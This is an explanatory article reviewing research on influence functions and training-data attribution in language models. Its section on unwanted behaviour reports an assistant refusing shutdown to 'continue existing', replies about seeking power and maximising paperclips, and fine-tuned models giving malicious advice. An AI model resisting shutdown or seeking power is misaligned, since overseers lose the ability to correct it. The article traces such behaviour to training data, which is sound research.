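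Many of the top-ranked sentences without the target pattern were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because "his" and "himself" both refer to the boy. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to the step that divides each gradient by its length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. A smaller group expressed the right relation with the wrong entity, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany for a question about the capital of France.

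Sentences with one entity are much more common than sentences with both, and a model can sometimes predict a fact from how often each name appears. The paired models support this, since the filtered model still predicted 398 of the 659 tested facts that the full Wikipedia model predicted correctly. The filter had also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the entities, unless that entity was very common. Some of the 66% may therefore be among the data whose removal made the model lose the fact, although the test counted them as misses.

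The design has other weaknesses. The researchers trained each model only once, and the filtered model got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. Some of the 261 facts that the filtered model lost may therefore be unrelated to the missing sentences. The filters also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample for the question pattern, only 62% of the sentences that the filter selected contained the pattern, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that did. Only 33 queries tested the "anymore" pattern, and even the largest models are far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

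### Indirect evidence, checked by retraining

The paired models can't show whether related sentences affected the output. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this by removing them. They trained five small language models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and used EK-FAC to rank every sentence by its influence on 15 grammatical patterns. They then picked the 60,000 most influential sentences other than direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the pattern itself. They retrained each model without those 60,000, using the same starting parameters and data order, and tested it on sentence pairs that hadn't been used to score influence.

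For all 15 patterns and all five models, removing a pattern's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy also fell further than when the researchers removed the 60,000 best keyword matches. The effects were specific to the pattern, with accuracy on any other pattern falling by a median of only 0.3 points.

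Direct evidence made up less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for 14 of the 15 patterns, and 34.1% for the other. The remaining sentences often shared part of the pattern's structure. For example, one test measures whether a model matches "themselves" to the right noun when a relative clause separates them, as in "patients who can sell some couch". One influential sentence for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which contains "themselves" but no relative clause.

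For some patterns, the evidence labelled "indirect" includes direct examples. The filter for agreement between words like "this" and their nouns recognises only nouns that appear in the test, so a sentence with "those products" counted as indirect evidence for "this sketch", although it directly demonstrates the same rule. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples the filters missed.

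Performance dropped most on patterns that the models had barely learned, where it may depend on a few sentences or on quirks of the test. The experiment also removed 60,000 sentences at once, so it shows only that they mattered as a group. A person reading an explanation sees perhaps ten examples, and the effect of removing only those is still unknown.

### Method error or a fact about learning

Some of the irrelevant examples are clearly errors of the method. For the question pattern, K-FAC's top ten contained the pattern about half the time and TrackStar's only 15% of the time. Both were explaining the same model, so the difference can't come from how that model learned. The short fragments and the failures that Yu and colleagues repaired also came from the calculation.

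But better calculations probably won't produce lists that contain only sentences stating the answer. Dai and colleagues' retraining shows that models rely on related text, and models could still reproduce many facts when trained without the sentences that stated them. In a larger model, Chang and colleagues similarly found that passages stating a fact changed the probability the model gave it much less than the passages TrackStar ranked first.

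A mismatch can also arise because the score measures more than the reader wants to know. The loss on "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" depends on everything that makes the sentence likely, including its grammar and the fact that a city name should come next. Sindlinger and colleagues' subtraction narrows the score to what separates the right answer from a wrong one. *Concept Influence* replaces the loss on a sample answer with a trait that the model represents internally, such as malice. In tests with planted data, this method separated the examples that had made a model misbehave from ordinary ones more cleanly than standard influence functions did.

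Looking at the list for a single output usually isn't enough to tell these causes apart. Dai and colleagues propose testing on grammar because linguists have independent theories about which sentences should help a learner. No comparable theory exists for facts, so when a top-ranked passage doesn't state the fact, researchers often can't tell whether it really influenced the output or is just noise.

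Suppose a chatbot correctly names Warsaw as the capital of Poland, and the explanation lists a news item datelined Warsaw, an article on Polish exports and a sentence about the capital of Hungary. The model may have learned the fact from thousands of such texts, or from a plain statement that the method ranked too low, so the list doesn't show that the chatbot made up its answer or that the explanation is broken. Readers can't use the list to check the answer either, because none of the three texts confirms it. A keyword search would work better for that.

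## What influence scores have shown in large language models

Researchers can learn more by comparing the lists of influential training examples for many outputs than by reading the list for one output. With large models, they mostly do this without retraining the model, so their conclusions depend on influence scores that they have checked only indirectly.

### Word overlap in a text classifier

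Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) gave an early demonstration with Google's language model BERT in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They trained BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. They suspected that it relied on word overlap, because a sentence that repeats the words of another often does follow from it. A pattern like this, which predicts the label without being the reason for it, is called a data artifact.

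The researchers computed influence scores for 30 test pairs from a dataset designed to expose reliance on matching words. One pair was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly answered that the second sentence follows from the first. One of the training examples that most supported this answer was "Because you're having fun" paired with an exact copy of itself, and the sentences in the other top pairs also shared most of their words. BERT may have got the answer right by matching words, without recognising that the first sentence is passive.

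One list could be a coincidence, so Han and colleagues measured how closely influence was related to word overlap across all the training examples. The relationship was about five times as strong for the special test pairs as for 50 ordinary ones. They warn that even a clear pattern is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for concluding that the model used the artifact. They also retrained the classifier without the most helpful 10% of the examples, which lowered its confidence by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it. This shows that the top-ranked examples mattered as a group, but not that word overlap was the reason.

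### How widely influence spreads

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), researchers at Anthropic applied influence functions to four large language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They used at least 50 queries, including factual sentences, code, maths problems and replies from an AI assistant. For most results, they used EK-FAC to search at least 10 million passages of pretraining text, or about 5 billion tokens.

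A score of 1 in this study means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. For the eight queries the researchers examined in detail, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. One query was "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index". The passage they show for the largest model, a jumble of notes on economic growth, scored 0.055, so one more copy of it would make the ending of the sentence only about 6% more likely.

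Influence was still spread unevenly. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language summary of the study, describes the typical reply as falling somewhere between splicing together a handful of passages and drawing equally on millions. So even if a chatbot listed the five most influential passages under its answer, they could account for very little of that answer.

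The researchers looked for replies that the assistant had copied from its training data and found no clear cases in ordinary conversation. To check that their method could detect copying, they used six famous quotations as queries. The top-ranked passages always contained the exact quotation, but their scores varied widely, so a low score is not evidence against copying. The top score was 0.452 for part of the Gettysburg Address but only 0.009 for Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. A likely reason is that the model already predicts Tolstoy's line almost perfectly, so another copy can't make it much more probable.

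### More abstract matches in larger models

The most consistent trend was that the top passages for the smallest model shared words with the query, while the top passages for the largest model shared the query's theme. In one query, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the top passages contained words such as "continue" and "existing", but they were about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and an Israeli coalition government. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

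Other queries followed the same pattern. For a word problem about selling clips, the passage shown for the smallest model came from a court case about clips that should have held up a lift, while the top passage for the largest model contained a solution to a trigonometry problem. For queries about simple facts, the difference between models was smaller, and even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer.

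The influence of English text on other languages also grew with model size. The researchers took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown reply and for a simple factual query, then translated both queries into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence increased steadily in larger models. The test covered only two queries, but it suggests that an explanation in one language may have to cite sources in another.

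Influence scores depended on word order more than the researchers expected. They invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and wrote passages to test how much each would influence the model's prediction of the name. Passages that mentioned the office before the name scored high, even when reworded, but those that put the name first scored much lower. Deleting the office from the name-first passages made no further difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone.

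Order had the same effect in translation. One passage of English sentences, each followed by its Chinese translation, had an influence score of 0.116 for a query that translated English into Chinese. With the order reversed, the score was 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone.

The researchers suggest that the model represents earlier words mainly in its lower layers and predicts the next words mainly in its upper layers. If so, training the model to process "George Washington" at the start of a sentence would change different parameters than training it to predict the name at the end. They stress that the finding concerns influence functions, which describe small changes near the finished model, and that the model might still learn the fact in both directions from full training. Either way, an explanation of why a model completed "The first President was" with Washington's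 name might leave out a page that begins "George Washington was the first President".

### Procedures for maths questions

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence scores to investigate whether models solve maths problems by retrieving answers they have seen. The researchers studied two Command R models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions. The maths questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. For every question, the researchers ranked the same 5 million passages of pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, by influence.

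Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answer to each question in the 500 highest-ranked passages. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger model's more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. They had chosen the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, which may have lowered both figures. Many of the passages with the right answer were in other languages, including Spanish and Portuguese.

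For the maths questions, the 500 most influential passages contained an answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Missing data does not fully explain this, because the 5 million passages contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these passages did not rank in the top 500.

The passages that did rank high often demonstrated a method. For the slope questions, code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. One was a short program that computes

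$$m=\frac{y_2-y_1}{x_2-x_1}$$

without any of the numbers in the question. A passage that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different passages.

To check whether similar wording had produced this overlap, the researchers repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the maths questions but needed no reasoning. Most of the correlation disappeared. They conclude that the models had learned procedures and applied them to new numbers, although some of the correlation between maths questions came from how the answers set out their steps.

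The conclusion rests on a sample of the data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead depend on rare passages the sample missed. They consider this unlikely because the top-ranked passages were clearly relevant and because simple subtraction and multiplication are common in training text. They also tested their method by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data, where removing the top-ranked documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

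An accurate explanation of a maths answer might therefore be a program and a textbook exercise with different numbers. A programmer could see how these relate to the question, but a non-programmer who wanted to check the answer probably could not.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that affect it

Chang and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by scoring the whole corpus they had used to train their 8-billion-parameter model. The queries in their main tests were 5,415 facts written as sentences to complete, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They had a second language model judge whether any of each method's top ten passages supported the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on just one of these passages and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

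| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the correct answer's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Text-similarity model | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar without its approximate Hessian | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages changed the model's prediction two and a half times as much. The second test favours gradient methods because they calculate their scores from a passage's gradient, and a training step moves the parameters along that gradient. It also measures the effect of seeing a passage once more at the end of training, which could differ from the effect of never having seen it.

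Many of TrackStar's passages had a plausible connection to the answer without stating it. One query asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, and the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Another query asked for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, and the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, perhaps because it associated the first name with Ethiopia. But some passages were irrelevant. When the query asked for the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about video games and comics.

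As the models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that better models rely more on text that supports their answers, though in their largest model a wide gap remained between the text that influenced an answer and the text that supported it.

They also traced 1,592 wrong answers, which is closer to what a person might want from an explanation. For 28.5% of them, the top ten passages included one that supported the "wrong" answer. Many of these answers were defensible. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the answer key listed him as a comedian. More often, the passages matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing. When it wrongly identified "Présent" as an English word, one top passage was a website notice that repeated "only available in English". A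 reader can't tell from the list which situation applies.

### Tracing unwanted behaviour

Developers want to know which data make a model behave badly, and tracing the shutdown reply to its training data was an early attempt to find out. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* also examines two other replies, in which the assistant planned to make paperclips until resources ran out and declared that it wanted to gain power. In the largest model, the passages with the highest influence scores for these replies were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI, and none contained sentences nearly identical to those in the replies.

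The researchers concluded that the assistant was probably imitating descriptions of such AIs rather than forming plans. They called the evidence weak because a model could learn to plan from so many passages that none of them would rank high. The scores also came from pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant, so they help explain how such a reply became possible but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it.

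Fine-tuning data are easier to study because they are small enough to search completely and test by retraining. A model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can begin to behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Concept Influence*, published in February 2026 by researchers at FAR.AI, EleutherAI and the University of Toronto, traced this behavior to training examples in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each of the four fine-tuning datasets was half ordinary and half bad examples, and another language model rated how "evil" the fine-tuned models' answers were.

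When asked how to get revenge, one fine-tuned model recommended a black-market weapon and added remarks about identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The researchers grouped the training examples by topic and calculated which groups had most influenced this answer. Ordinary influence functions ranked the groups on legal terms, tax relief and cooking near the top. Because the loss covers every word of the answer, training examples that make its legal phrases more likely can score as high as those that make its malicious advice more likely.

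Their alternative measures influence on the trait itself. Let $a(q)$ be the model's internal activations as it processes the query, and let $v$ be a direction in which these activations shift when the model acts maliciously. The strength of the trait is then $v^\top a(q)$, and the method uses the gradient of this number in place of the query's loss gradient $g_q$. For the revenge answer, the top topics became slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which came almost entirely from the bad half of the data.

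Retraining supported the new ranking. On all four datasets, removing the top-ranked examples reduced the "evil" ratings more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training only on the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more malicious than training on the full mixture.

Part of this improvement may come from knowing which trait to look for. A much simpler method computes $v^\top a(z)$ for each training example $z$, without gradients or a Hessian. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds. It gave the best results overall on a real collection of assistant conversations, though it sometimes failed on a dataset of mathematical mistakes. Both methods require someone to specify the trait in advance, and a user who only finds an answer strange may not be able to do that.

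*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) gives another reason why ordinary scores can be noisy. The effect of one training example spreads thinly over a vast number of parameters and is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Its proposed method also uses the model's internal representations and can identify individual phrases as well as whole documents.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of career advice, all of it wrong. Their query combined the model's ten answers to each of 44 questions and contrasted the misaligned answers with the acceptable ones. For comparison, they used WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. They then tried various ways of choosing 20% of the examples to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each.

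| Examples removed | Share of misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores therefore carried information that the harmfulness ratings missed. This result is better than that of Li and colleagues, whose influence methods failed to find the harmful examples in tests on chat models. The contrast between good and bad answers in the query may partly explain the difference. Paulo and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted the effect of large groups of examples, which is a different task from finding the one example behind a single answer.

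Even the lowest-ranked examples were harmful, so a low rank doesn't mean an example is safe. A model trained only on a low-ranked 5% of the data still gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for a high-ranked 5%.

The ranking also depended on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the test on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Scores from one model helped somewhat in choosing which data to remove for another, but each model's own scores worked best. A developer without the computing resources to score a large model would therefore lose accuracy by using a smaller model's scores instead.

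### How researchers read the lists

The researchers' choice of which outputs to explain limits how far the findings apply. Ruis and colleagues chose maths tasks that their models solved at least 80% of the time, and limited memory kept them to about 80 questions per model. Chang and colleagues published influential passages for arithmetic, common-sense questions and open-ended text, but measured their method's performance only on short facts in fixed sentence patterns. These choices are reasonable, but they leave open whether the findings would hold for a long answer about, say, a tenancy dispute.

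Studies of pretraining also leave out later stages of training. Ruis and colleagues ignored the fine-tuning data that taught their models to follow instructions. Many chatbots also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from ratings of its own attempts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) addresses attribution for that stage, where the training examples are the model's own outputs.

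Interpreting the passages also required judgement. The Anthropic researchers normally skipped passages in which a few tokens carried nearly all the influence, because these often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether such passages were errors or genuine influences. In some illustrations, they also showed the second-, third- or fourth-ranked passage for the largest model instead of the first. They disclose this and print longer lists in an appendix, but readers who see only the illustrations may get too favourable an impression. Ruis and colleagues likewise report that the top passage for one maths question was unrelated to it.

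As a partial check, the Anthropic researchers paid crowdworkers to summarise the top passages for seven queries and explain how they related to the output. The workers, who saw only the queries, the passages and brief instructions, judged most of the passages relevant. The researchers were therefore not alone in seeing a connection, but this doesn't show that the passages influenced the model, since people would probably find keyword search results relevant too. *Concept Influence* cautions against relying on such readings because people notice different patterns, overlook others and tend to find what they expect.

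Drawing a conclusion from the lists also took a lot of work. To find answers to the questions in the passages, Ruis and colleagues wrote keywords for every question and read through the matches in the top 100 passages. They then had a language model with about 100 billion parameters examine the top 500 passages for each question, about 40,000 question-passage pairs per model, and checked the answers it found by hand. The evidence that the models had learned procedures came from comparing questions with one another and with the control questions, which a person who asks a chatbot one question and sees five passages cannot do.

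## Which examples to show: tests of short explanations

A person who asks for an explanation will read perhaps five or ten training examples, so a program has to cut a ranking of thousands or millions down to a short list. The simplest rule is to show the examples with the highest influence scores. This rule can produce a poor explanation even when the scores are accurate, because the same odd examples appear for many queries and the top examples often repeat one another.

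### The same outliers for many queries

An outlier here is a training example that the model fits badly because it is mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual. Its gradient is large, so removing it shifts the parameters a lot and changes the loss on many queries, including ones barely related to it.

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often the same training images appear in explanations of different predictions. They listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test photographs from CIFAR-10. The lists had 50,000 entries in total but contained only 4,869 different images. On average, the classifier gave the correct labels of these images a probability of just 51%. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the average was 27%.

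Their remedy, relative influence or RelatIF, divides each score by a measure of how much the training example affects the model as a whole. One version uses the distance that the parameters move, and the other uses the square root of the example's self-influence:

$$\frac{\text{score}(z,q)}{\lVert H^{-1}g_z\rVert}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\text{score}(z,q)}{\sqrt{\text{score}(z,z)}}$$

An influence score depends on how far an example moves the parameters and how well the direction of that movement matches the query. Suppose an outlier moves them by 10 units with a match of 0.2, and a typical example moves them by 1 unit with a match of 0.9. Multiplying distance by match gives scores of 2.0 and 0.9, so the outlier ranks first. Dividing each score by the distance moved leaves 0.2 and 0.9, so the typical example ranks first.

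With RelatIF, the lists for the 10,000 photographs contained about 26,400 different images, and the average probability of their labels rose above 90%. Barshan and colleagues also retrained the digit model without the top-ranked example, for 100 test digits in turn:

| Top example chosen by | Rise in loss on the query | Movement of the parameters | Overall change in loss on the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
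| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF (first version) | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Similarity of the pixels | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

RelatIF's choices had about four fifths as much effect on the query as the top influences did, and roughly a tenth as much effect on everything else. They also look more sensible. For a network that classifies surnames by language, the top influences on classifying "Vasyukov" as Russian included "Tokovoi" and "Bakai", Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese. RelatIF instead returned "Gasyukov", "Tzarakov" and other names ending in "kov". Barshan and colleagues expected users to prefer such lists but did not test this with people.

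*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the single top-ranked example belonged to the class that the model predicted, because a user is unlikely to accept a photograph of a dog as a reason for the answer "cat". Across six datasets of images, text and tables, influence functions passed 37% of the time and RelatIF 78%. Gradient similarity passed 99.6% of the time when each gradient was divided by its length. Influence functions selected the very few training examples with extremely large gradients almost regardless of the query.

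The test measures whether an explanation looks plausible, not whether it is correct. The dog images that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish would fail it. Gradient similarity passes partly because leaving out the Hessian favours examples with the query's label, as it did for Koh and Liang's handwritten digits.

Outliers are sometimes the right examples to show, as with the four children in the hospital data. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) found that existing methods tend to return outliers, but that suppressing them can make explanations less correct.

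### Examples that repeat one another

If the training data contain several near-copies of a record, their scores will be nearly the same and they may fill the whole list. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, choose a set $S$ of $m$ examples that is both influential and varied, by maximising

$$\sum_{z\in S}\text{score}(z)\;+\;\gamma\,R(S)$$

Here $R(S)$ measures diversity, which in the main version falls as the chosen examples become more similar. $\gamma$ sets how much diversity counts. The program adds one example at a time, always the one that raises the total most. On pictures of clothing, a 10% reduction in influence allowed a 50% increase in diversity.

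The extra variety can reveal a second cause of a problem. Bhatt and colleagues looked for the law students whose records contributed most to the gap between a model's accuracy for men and for women. The eight students chosen by influence alone had all passed their first year, mostly with modest test scores, and seven were men. DIVINE's eight also included five women with high grades who had failed.

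Varied lists also have drawbacks. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that DIVINE can return a diverse set of outliers. A varied list can also hide how common a pattern is. If a bank listed only one of the two farm loans from the earlier example, that loan's score would not show how much the two matter together.

Bhatt and colleagues tested DIVINE with 20 people who had experience in computer science. Participants saw ten training images and rated the model's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.1 with DIVINE's images and 2.6 with those from influence functions. One participant said that more variety made the model more trustworthy, but variety in the images is not evidence that the model was right. For a misclassified item of clothing, ten of the 20 participants found DIVINE's examples most useful, six preferred RelatIF's and four preferred those from influence functions. One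 participant objected that DIVINE's lists could contain "conflicting" items.

A second test came closer to measuring understanding. Another 20 people saw dots on a grid, coloured by the model's prediction, and drew a line where they thought the prediction changed. Bhatt and colleagues scored the direction of each line, with 1 for a perfect match. With ten dots, the average score was 0.99 for DIVINE, 0.39 for influence functions and 0.33 for random dots. Spread-out dots naturally show a straight boundary better than clustered ones, and few real models can be drawn on a grid.

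### Matching the examples to the purpose

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, argue that the choice of examples should depend on why a person wants the explanation. Their method sorts influential examples into four groups, by the sign of the score and by whether the example's label matches the prediction. The five applicants in the loan table cover all four:

| Group | Score | Label | Applicants | Intended reading |
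|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | positive | decline | A, B | People like these were refused |
| Support by contrast | positive | approve | D | Someone more like D would get the loan |
| Oppose | negative | approve | C | She resembles C, who got the loan |
| Oppose by contrast | negative | decline | E | She does not resemble E, who was refused |

For a prediction that the user considers correct, AIDE shows the two support groups to illustrate the model's boundary between classes. For an ambiguous case, it shows "support" and "oppose" so that the user can weigh the two possible answers. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups to help the user look for the cause.

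Within each group, AIDE keeps only examples with extreme scores, then selects a few using a weighted sum of influence, similarity to the query and diversity. In the experiments, similarity had a weight of 0.8 and influence 0.2, so Applicant D, who has nothing in common with the woman, would probably not be shown.

In one case, a classifier mistook a fish for a dog. People appeared in the "support" and "oppose" photographs but not in the "support by contrast" ones, which suggested that the classifier associated people with dogs. Nematov and colleagues then found other photographs of fish with people that it had also misclassified. This kind of explanation is more informative than five photographs of similar dogs, but the user has to compare the groups and notice what is missing from one.

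They also planted labelling rules in a collection of text messages. For one rule, they added 110 messages in French and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate. When the query was in French, French messages made up 99% of AIDE's "support" examples and 90% of its "oppose" examples. The figures were 93% and 91% for influence functions, but only 59% and 25% for RelatIF. The inconsistent labels gave the French messages a high loss, so RelatIF ranked them lower. The comparison did not include a plain similarity search, which might also have found French messages for a French query.

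Nematov and colleagues then showed AIDE's explanations to 33 volunteers, including professors, doctoral students and master's students. For a wrong prediction, 88% of those with advanced knowledge of machine learning agreed that the explanation helped them understand it, compared with 67% of the others. Everyone agreed that the contrast between groups of examples was useful. But the volunteers saw no other method's explanations, and nobody checked whether their conclusions about the model were correct.

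### Ten influential examples against ten random ones

In January 2026, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, proposed a way to test a short list without retraining or asking people. Their selection relevance score measures how well the gradients of the chosen examples, mixed together, reproduce the gradient of the query. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the $i$-th chosen example and $t_i$ is its share of the mixture, the score in decibels is

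$$10\log_{10}\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_q\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_q-\sum_i t_i g_i\rVert^2}$$

The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so irrelevant examples can't cancel each other out. A score of 0 means the mixture is as far from the query's gradient as a list of zeros is. At +10, the squared error is a tenth of the error for the list of zeros, and at −10 it is ten times that error.

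Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned adapters for three small language models, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with half a billion. They ranked 86,600 training examples for each of 1,000 queries, using DataInf, LESS and keyword search, and then tried different ways of choosing from each ranking. The table gives the average scores for ten examples:

| Ten examples chosen | DataInf | LESS | Keyword search |
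|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential, or best keyword matches | −22.9 | −22.3 | +22.2 |
| By AIDE | −20.7 | −20.4 | +22.1 |
| By DIVINE | −17.3 | −19.6 | +23.8 |
| By Schoenegger and Roth's method | −20.3 | −20.2 | +30.0 |
| At random | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Least influential, or worst keyword matches | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

"Most influential" here means the largest scores, whether positive or negative. Choosing only the most helpful examples was hardly better, at about −22. Schoenegger and Roth's own method starts with the 100 highest-ranked examples and picks a few that together represent the rest. It scored better than taking the top ten, but every list of highly influential examples still scored far below a random one.

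Schoenegger and Roth conclude that showing the most influential examples conflicts with the aim of showing examples that support the prediction. They add that an influential example may not resemble the query. They argue that the least influential examples score well because removing them is least likely to change the prediction, which they consider desirable in a supporting explanation. But these examples would not help someone who wants to know which data affected an answer, because they had almost no effect on it.

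Part of the result may have a simpler explanation: the formula can give a list a very low score because its examples have large gradients, the same feature that makes outliers influential. Suppose a list contains one example whose gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's but is ten times as long. Its share must be 1, so the squared error is 81 times the baseline and the score is −19. An irrelevant example with a gradient close to zero would score about 0. However, when Schoenegger and Roth dropped the rule that the shares add up to 1 in preliminary experiments, the order of the strategies changed little.

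They also checked the relevance score against fine-tuning. They trained each model for one more step on the chosen examples and measured whether its original output became more likely than after a step on random examples. Across all lists, the correlation between this change in likelihood and the relevance score was only 0.09. For lists that scored above 0, it was 0.58. For these lists, the correlation was about 0.5 in each model with keyword search but negative in all three with DataInf and LESS, from −0.06 to −0.42.

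Schoenegger and Roth warn that a relevant list may still misrepresent what the model learned from. Their experiments can't show whether the influence lists scored badly because the estimates were wrong. They also can't rule out that the keyword matches had little or no effect during training. The result is a reason not to show users the top ten by default, but it does not establish that keyword search explains the model better.

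### Different methods, different lists

The choice of attribution method changes the list even more than the choice of selection rule. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (November 2026) compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal representations, separate text-similarity models and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, including maths, code and reading comprehension, and used each method to rank 1,000 training documents.

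Rankings from methods in the same family agreed moderately at best, and rankings from different families were close to unrelated. Schoenegger and Roth then tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. The only pairs from different families to exceed 65% matched a method based on shared words with one based on text similarity. These patterns changed little from model to model.

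They then looked more closely at top-five lists in OLMo 3, using the query from each dataset on which two methods agreed most. Even for these queries, the lists based on gradients and on shared words had only one or two examples in common. For one query from the instruction-following data, the gradient method returned three examples about safety and two with no apparent connection to the query. All five examples chosen using the model's internal representations involved the same kind of task as the query. The word-based lists often reflected stock phrases that recur in the prompts.

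The study did not test which method was right, and some disagreement is expected because the families measure different things. But a reader shown only one list usually can't tell that another method would have produced a different one. Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that best suits their claim. A bank, for instance, could run several methods and show a refused applicant the list that made the refusal look most reasonable. Schoenegger and Roth suggest combining methods from different families for a fuller picture, but a lay user would then have to reconcile several conflicting lists.

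### What the list leaves out

An influence score applies to a whole training example, so the reader has to guess which part of it was important. For instance, the calculation did not single out the letters "kov" in "Gasyukov" and "Tzarakov", though a reader could easily conclude from these names that the network recognised that ending.

A list of ten examples doesn't show how large their effect was compared with the rest of the training data. They look the same on screen whether they account for half of the total influence or a thousandth of it. Some of the remedies make this harder to see. After the division in RelatIF, a score is no longer a predicted change in loss. The shares in the selection relevance score add up to 100% within the list, so an example with a share of 40% might still have had a negligible effect on the answer.

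**What a negative score means.** A harmful record isn't necessarily a wrong one, and its sign flips if the target changes. Nematov and colleagues show how the size of the score changes too when there are only two classes. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to "decline", then

$$\text{score}(z,\text{decline})=-\frac{1-p}{p}\;\text{score}(z,\text{approve})$$

In the loan example $p$ is 0.7, so applicant C's score of −0.008 for "decline" corresponds to about +0.019 for "approve", the answer C's record favoured. The factor in front can also become very large. If the model had given the correct label a probability of only 5%, a record with a score of +0.001 for the model's wrong answer would have a score of −0.019 for the correct one. That score would be so negative mostly because the model was confident in its mistake, but a reader who saw only the list might blame the record.

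## Interviews and surveys: what developers and other users want

Few researchers who develop attribution methods have asked the intended users what they need. Those who have asked spoke mostly to small groups of professionals. Developers said they wanted help finding faults in their data, while other users wanted to know whether to trust an answer. Influence scores are much better suited to the developers' task.

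### Four users and six developers

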